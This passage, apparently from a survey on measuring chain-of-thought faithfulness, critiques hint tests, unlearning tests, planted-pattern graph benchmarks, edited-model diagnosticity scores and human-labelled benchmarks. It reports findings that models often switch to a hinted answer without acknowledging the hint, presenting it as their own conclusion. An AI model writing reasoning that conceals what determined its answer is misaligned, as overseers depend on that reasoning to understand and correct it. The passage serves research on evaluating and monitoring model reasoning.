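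Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the test on three families of open models. Weak models often gave the same answer twice because they favoured a particular letter. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the agreement rate by how often a model chose the same letter again after the options were shuffled. Across models and datasets, accuracy explained 74 per cent of the variation in the corrected score, compared with 2.5 per cent for the original. They conclude that the agreement rate is a doubtful measure of faithfulness.

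Part of that correlation comes from the correction itself. The division roughly quadruples the score of a model that always finds the right one of four options, because that model keeps its letter after only about a quarter of shuffles. It doesn't change the score of a model that always answers "A", which keeps its letter every time. Accurate models would therefore look less faithful even if accuracy and agreement were unrelated. The objection that high accuracy forces agreement does not depend on the correction.

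In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) count only questions that the model answers the same way with and without written reasoning, whether or not the answer is right. They exclude other questions because they can't be confident that the model used the same reasoning both times. They then adjust the model's weights to make it forget the content of one reasoning step, and ask the question again without written reasoning. A changed answer suggests that the model had been using that content.

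Tutek and colleagues also planted mistakes in the written reasoning for the same questions. Making the model forget a step changed the answer more often than planting a mistake did in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. For LLaMA-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, forgetting a step changed the answer 39.6 per cent of the time, and a planted mistake changed it 16.2 per cent of the time. Tutek and colleagues suggest that tests with planted mistakes may understate faithfulness.

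The selection rule probably contributes to this difference, because the published rates cover only questions that the model answers the same way with or without writing out its reasoning. Suppose writing out the reasoning changes the answer to 30 questions out of 100, and a planted mistake would alter 25 of those answers and 14 of the other 70. The mistake would then alter 20 per cent of answers in the selected sample of 70, but 39 per cent of answers across all 100 questions.

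*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the forgetting test to an even narrower group of cases. It keeps the agreement rule and also requires that a test with hints has already classified the reasoning as unfaithful.

### Cases where a hint changed the answer

Tests with hints count only the cases where adding a hint to a question makes the model switch to the hinted answer. Researchers then check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. Yanda Chen and others applied this rule to two models in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

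The rule suits the question, because a model can't conceal an influence that the hint never had. But the rate covers only questions on which the hint changed the answer, and these differ between models. Young extended the test to 12 open models and 498 exam questions, and analysed 10,276 switched answers in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4 judged that MiniMax-M2.5 acknowledged the hint in 73.1 per cent of its 554 switches, and Qwen3.5-27B in 68.3 per cent of its 1,308. Although these rates are close, MiniMax had about 149 unacknowledged switches and Qwen about 415. Across all questions, then, the hint changed Qwen's answer without acknowledgement almost three times as often as MiniMax's.

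### What counts as acknowledging a hint

Even for a fixed set of cases, the result depends on how researchers classify the reasoning. Young ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then passed unmatched cases to a panel of three language models. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The table gives the percentage of cases that each classifier counted as faithful, with the model's rank among the 12 in brackets.

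| Model | Word search | Search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 (1st) | 68.3 (7th) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 (4th) | 74.8 (5th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 (9th) | 81.0 (3rd) |
| All 12 models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

The comparison between the last two columns is the most reliable. Young's word-search results for the separate types of hint imply an overall rate of about 82 per cent, which is inconsistent with the 74.4 per cent figure.

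The rates from the last two classifiers differ most for hints that appeal to someone's opinion, at 97.3 per cent for the search and panel and 53.9 per cent for Sonnet. For example, a model may write that a professor suggested B, analyse the problem and then say that it also arrives at B. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet doesn't, because the reasoning presents B as the model's own conclusion. For these hints, the search and panel found 883 acknowledgements that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet found only two that they had missed.

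Young considers both readings defensible and has no human labels to check them against. Sonnet's reading seems better in this example for judging whether reasoning reports what determined the answer. The sample contains only cases where the answer changed to match the hint, so a claim to have reached B independently is probably false. Sonnet can also be too generous. It accepted a remark about the "expected format" as a reference to an answer hidden in the question's metadata.

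The count also depends on which text is searched. In *Lie to Me*, Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of cases when he searched the models' thinking, but in only 28.6 per cent when he searched their answers.

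## Testing the measures against known answers

Young's classifiers disagreed, and nothing in the data could show which was right. All measures of explanations have this problem, because nobody can look up how much an explanation affected a model. Researchers therefore test the measures on cases they have set up so that they know the answer. They plant a pattern in the data, change the facts a model works from, or ask questions that reveal why it answered as it did.

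The simplest test uses a solver with known behaviour. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan did this before testing real models. They scored a baseline, faithful by design, on 50 edited arithmetic problems, and it responded appropriately to every edit. A solver that copied an unchanged hint would have failed. This check can expose errors in the scoring, but it can't show how well a measure works on a trained network, because nobody designed that network's behaviour.

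### Planted patterns

Most tests of graph explanations use a planted pattern, or motif, that determines a graph's label. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the Explanation-Generalization Score, generated 750 graphs for each of two such datasets. In one, the positive graphs contain triangles. They made each negative graph by generating a positive one and removing an edge from each triangle. An explanation of a positive prediction counts as correct if it picks out the triangles.

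This reference describes how the researchers made the labels, but a network can learn to predict them in another way. Breaking the triangles removes edges, for example, so a network could rely partly on how densely the nodes are connected. Many graph networks also have trouble recognising triangles. They update each node using only its neighbours, so if all nodes have the same features, two separate triangles produce the same output as one ring of six nodes, because every node has two neighbours in both graphs. Zhang and colleagues gave the nodes features that encode their position in the graph, which may help a network tell such graphs apart.

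A network can also use only part of a pattern. The usual house pattern has six edges, three of which form the triangular roof. A network that only has to distinguish houses from cycles could use the roof alone. An explainer that returned just the roof would then correctly show what the network used, but it would find only half of the "true" edges, while an explainer that returned the whole house would find them all. The second explainer would score higher on recall, the reference that Fang and colleagues used to test OAR. Both would score the same on precision, which Wu and colleagues used to test DSE.

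A score based on planted patterns therefore tests both the network and the measure, which is why Zheng and colleagues' reversed ranking for one GIN network was hard to interpret. Even a network that classifies every house correctly could be using only the roof, not the whole planted pattern. The mismatch may be larger in Zhang and colleagues' molecular data, where the reference explanations came from experts, who know which atoms give a molecule its properties but not which atoms a particular network has learned to use.

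Researchers could check whether the network uses the pattern before treating the pattern as a reference. They could remove one edge from each triangle in a positive graph, then restore those edges and remove the same number elsewhere. If only the first change affects the prediction, the network is probably using the triangles. For text, CEBaB and LIBERTy take the reference from the model's own outputs on edited texts, so they don't have to assume that the model uses a particular pattern.

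### Two models that give the same answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, build the truth into the model instead of the data. They edit the facts available to a language model to make two versions that should give the same answer for different reasons. An explanation that fits one version is then unfaithful to the other. They use four tasks:

| Task | Question | Facts for version 1 | Facts for version 2 | Answer of both |
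|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer | No |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to what? | Paris is the capital of France | Lyon is the capital, and Paris is a city in France | France |
| Counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | An apple is a fruit and a dog is an animal | An apple is an animal and a dog is a fruit | 2 |
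| Several steps | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood, who has seven? | Baldwin has three | Baldwin has four | No |

A measure scores both explanations for one version of the model. Its causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score, with ties counting as half:

D = (1/n) Σ d_i

where n is the number of pairs and d_i is 1 if the faithful explanation in pair i scores higher, 0.5 if the two scores are equal, and 0 if it scores lower. Random scores would give 0.5. The idea comes from earlier work by Chan and others, who used random importance scores as the unfaithful explanations. Zaman and Srivastava needed another source because random text is not a meaningful explanation.

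They tested six measures:

- Filler Tokens replaces every character of the reasoning with three dots.
- Early Answering cuts the reasoning short and asks for the answer immediately.
- Adding Mistakes has another model replace a word in the reasoning with its opposite.
- Paraphrasing has another model reword the reasoning. A large effect counts against the explanation, because the meaning should be the same.
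- CC-SHAP uses Shapley values to check whether the same input words contribute to the answer and to the explanation.
- Simulatability asks whether the explanation helps a smaller model to predict the answer.

The first three use the fall in the probability of the predicted answer as their score, and Paraphrasing uses one minus that fall.

### How reliable the edits were

For the main results, Zaman and Srivastava put the new facts in the prompt, a method called in-context editing. They also wrote the explanations themselves or generated them from the facts, because a model's own explanation might not mention the edited fact. To check the edits, they measured how well the edited model predicted the words of each explanation. It should predict the faithful one better. It nearly always did in fact-checking, and usually did in counting and multi-step questions. In the analogies it did so in under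 half of the pairs, probably because the new facts contradicted well-known ones about capital cities. Zaman and Srivastava therefore call the analogy results unreliable.

Failed edits can hide a good measure. Suppose an edit works in a share r of the pairs, and the measure picks the explanation that really is faithful with probability a. If a failed edit swaps the two labels and the measure is equally accurate on all pairs, then

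D = r a + (1 − r)(1 − a)

With a = 0.9, a measure scores 0.90 if the edits always work, 0.74 if they work 80 per cent of the time, and 0.50 if they work half the time. If they work less than half the time, a good measure scores worse than chance.

The table shows the results for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order. The average leaves out the analogies.

| Measure | Fact-checking | Counting | Several steps | Analogy | Average |
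|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Early Answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.63 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.48 |

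Filler Tokens was the only measure that beat chance on every task with both models. Zaman and Srivastava also say that no other measure clearly beat chance on the multi-step questions. But CC-SHAP scored 0.66 on those questions with Gemma when the explanation came after the answer, which is well above chance for 200 questions.

Simulatability scored between 0.50 and 0.51 throughout. This is weak evidence against the measure, because the test's design makes a low score almost inevitable. Both explanations in a pair lead to the same answer, so they help the smaller model equally.

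### Why Filler Tokens did best

Filler Tokens won partly because of what this test compares. Let p(e) be the probability of the answer when the model reads explanation e, and p₀ the probability when it reads dots. The faithful explanation scores p(faithful) − p₀ and the unfaithful one p(unfaithful) − p₀. If the dots and the predicted answer are the same in both cases, p₀ cancels out, and the faithful explanation wins whenever

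p(faithful) > p(unfaithful)

Suppose a model has been told that Rihanna is a researcher. It answers "no" with probability 0.95 after reading that she is a researcher, 0.90 after reading that she is a lawyer, and 0.70 after reading dots. Subtracting the probability for dots gives the two explanations scores of 0.25 and 0.20. The faithful explanation scores higher, as it would without the subtraction.

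In the standard version, longer explanations become longer rows of dots, so p₀ can differ slightly between the two explanations. Zaman and Srivastava also tried replacing each explanation with the same short group of symbols, which makes p₀ the same for both. This raised the score on every task except counting, where it stayed about the same. They suggest that the shorter replacement helps because it is a more natural input, but removing random differences in p₀ could also account for the improvement.

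Filler Tokens may therefore be detecting whether an explanation agrees with the new fact in the prompt, since a contradiction would make the model less confident. A second editing method, MEMIT, helps test this because it changes the model's weights instead of the prompt. On counting with Qwen, the Filler Tokens score fell from 0.63 to 0.50 with MEMIT, even though MEMIT's edits were more reliable there. This supports the suspicion, but on analogies, where MEMIT's edits were also more reliable, the score rose from 0.56 to 0.77. On fact-checking, the score fell to 0.50, but the edits worked much less often.

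The results for Paraphrasing also fit this account. When the model starts out confident in its answer, the answer's probability has more room to fall, which helps Filler Tokens and hurts Paraphrasing. On counting, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, Filler Tokens scored 0.90 and Paraphrasing scored 0.14. A score of 0.14 means that Paraphrasing gave the unfaithful explanation the higher score most of the time, so it detected a real difference but scored it in the wrong direction. Zaman and Srivastava found no consistent trend with model size. They report that the results depend heavily on whether a rise in the answer's probability counts as a negative score, as in their main tests, or as an effect like any other.

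The original form of these measures only records whether the answer changes. In this form, Filler Tokens scored between 0.44 and 0.50 with Qwen, no better than chance. The low scores probably reflect frequent ties, because two explanations that lead to the same answer will often both pass or both fail. Wang and colleagues chose Filler Tokens and Early Answering to evaluate CASE because Zaman and Srivastava had found them among the most reliable, but they describe Filler Tokens as checking whether the answer changes. This form may still be useful for comparing averages over many questions.

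Diagnosticity tests whether a measure distinguishes faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, which is slightly different from testing whether it estimates the size of an effect accurately. In the example, reading that Rihanna is a lawyer raises the probability of "no" from 0.70 to 0.90. This effect is real even though the explanation misstates the fact the model was given. A measure could estimate the effects of both faithful and unfaithful explanations perfectly and still score 0.5 if the faithful ones had no larger effects. A low score is a reason not to treat the effect as a sign of faithfulness, but it doesn't show that the measurement is wrong.

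This test works only for measures that can give an individual score to an explanation someone else wrote. That excludes methods that change the question and check how the model's explanation changes, such as the tests with hints and Matton and colleagues' comparison of effects with stated reasons.

### Cases built from hints

Bona Fide, a benchmark by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), uses answers whose cause is known, without changing the model. According to Pan and Pan, it uses questions that the model answers correctly outright and responses that follow a wrong hint. Gur-Arieh et al. state their conclusion about the existing measures in the paper's title, *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*.

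A wrong hint is a good way to establish a cause because the model has little other reason to choose that particular wrong answer, though it would sometimes choose it anyway. If a model gets 20 per cent of four-option questions wrong without a hint, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, it will choose any one of them about 7 per cent of the time. If it chooses the hinted option 30 per cent of the time with the hint, roughly a fifth of those answers would have occurred without it. Asking each question without the hint as well would identify most of them.

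*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a later paper by Zaman and Srivastava, argues that reasoning is not necessarily unfaithful just because it fails to mention a hint that changed the answer. The hint might have acted through the reasoning, as in Macar and colleagues' "nudged" examples, and the reasoning would then have had a real effect. Zaman and Srivastava recommend using mediation analysis and corruption tests as well as hints. But corruption tests also need checking against known cases, so agreement between hint tests and corruption tests would be more convincing than either alone.

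Testing a measure on questions the model can answer correctly without reasoning has a different weakness, because the model may still use any reasoning it does write. If a researcher labelled all such reasoning unnecessary, they would mark a measure wrong for finding a real effect.

### Labels from human readers

Other benchmarks use human judgements of the reasoning as their reference. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) contains over 1,000 pieces of reasoning by four language models in four subject areas. Annotators labelled each one as faithful or not, explained why and marked the steps that supported their judgement. The benchmark compares eleven methods of detecting unfaithful reasoning. Some alter the text, some use the model's output probabilities, and others ask a language model to judge.

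Unlike edited models and synthetic explanations, human labels cover ordinary reasoning that a model wrote by itself. But a reader sees only the text, so someone who reads "No, Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" cannot tell whether the model had been told that she is a lawyer or that she is a researcher, and would have to give the same label in both cases. Readers can notice a step that contradicts the answer or doesn't follow from earlier steps, but they cannot tell whether a sound derivation influenced the answer.

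C2-Faith, by Mittal and Arike (2026), starts from reasoning in which people approved every step, then alters it and tests whether language models acting as judges notice. The researchers know where the flaw is because they put it there. However, because the change is to the text, the benchmark tests whether a judge can recognise flawed reasoning, not whether the reasoning determined an answer.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares automatic measures with human labels on a benchmark of this kind. Its main result, stated in the subtitle, is that the measures fail to detect unfaithfulness when models answer incorrectly. If so, tests that include only correct answers would make the measures look better than they are.

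The same paper found that the benchmark's documentation and data were inconsistent about the meaning of the four codes that label types of reasoning. The published accuracy figures for each model could be reproduced only with the meanings used in the data, which showed that the documentation was wrong. The benchmark's maintainers later corrected it. Anyone who had relied on the old documentation could have tested a measure against the wrong categories.

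### From test cases to ordinary models

No measure performs best on every test, and the best one often depends on how researchers created the known answers, as the reversal between CEBaB and LIBERTy showed. In Zaman and Srivastava's test, the new fact was in the prompt, and the best measure was one that gives higher scores to explanations consistent with the prompt. Such a result is good evidence about similar cases but weaker evidence about unedited models.

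To check part of this, Zaman and Srivastava replaced their explanations with ones of up to 100 tokens that Qwen wrote itself.

| Measure | Fact-checking | Counting | Several steps | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Early Answering | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

Filler Tokens lost its lead, and Paraphrasing, previously the weakest of the five measures of written reasoning, became the best overall. Zaman and Srivastava report that the differences between the two kinds of explanation are not statistically significant, but the leading measure's fall from 0.83 to 0.49 on fact-checking is hard to dismiss. They also found that, in counting and analogies, the model's own explanations often failed to reflect the edits. In those cases, neither explanation in a pair may be faithful, so we can learn little about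 a measure from a score near 0.5. They do not report the same problem for fact-checking, where the drop was largest.

The results may also not hold for longer explanations. The explanations in these tests are typically a sentence or two, far shorter than the solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied. A model can't correct a mistake later in a one-sentence explanation, so Early Answering's second place doesn't resolve Bogdan and colleagues' objection to forcing an early answer.

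The evidence on planted mistakes is more consistent. Adding Mistakes was close to chance in most of Zaman and Srivastava's comparisons, which is further reason to doubt low scores on such tests. Tutek and colleagues' forgetting test and Macar and colleagues' inserted sentences had already raised doubts about those scores.

Researchers can also test explanations on ordinary models, without building in a known answer. In research on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic judges an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model will do when the input changes. An AI agent investigates a behaviour by editing the prompt, measures the effect of each edit over 30 responses, and summarises the experiments in an explanation.

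This approach can separate the two explanations of the Rihanna answer. Both predict "no" to the original question, so Simulatability could not distinguish them. But if the question is whether Rihanna is a researcher, the first explanation predicts "yes" and the second predicts "no", and running the model once would show which is right. The test can still miss a wrong explanation if the changed inputs are poorly chosen. Suppose a wolf classifier relies on snow, and every altered photograph either keeps both the snow and the wolf or removes both. An explanation based on the wolf will then predict every result correctly.
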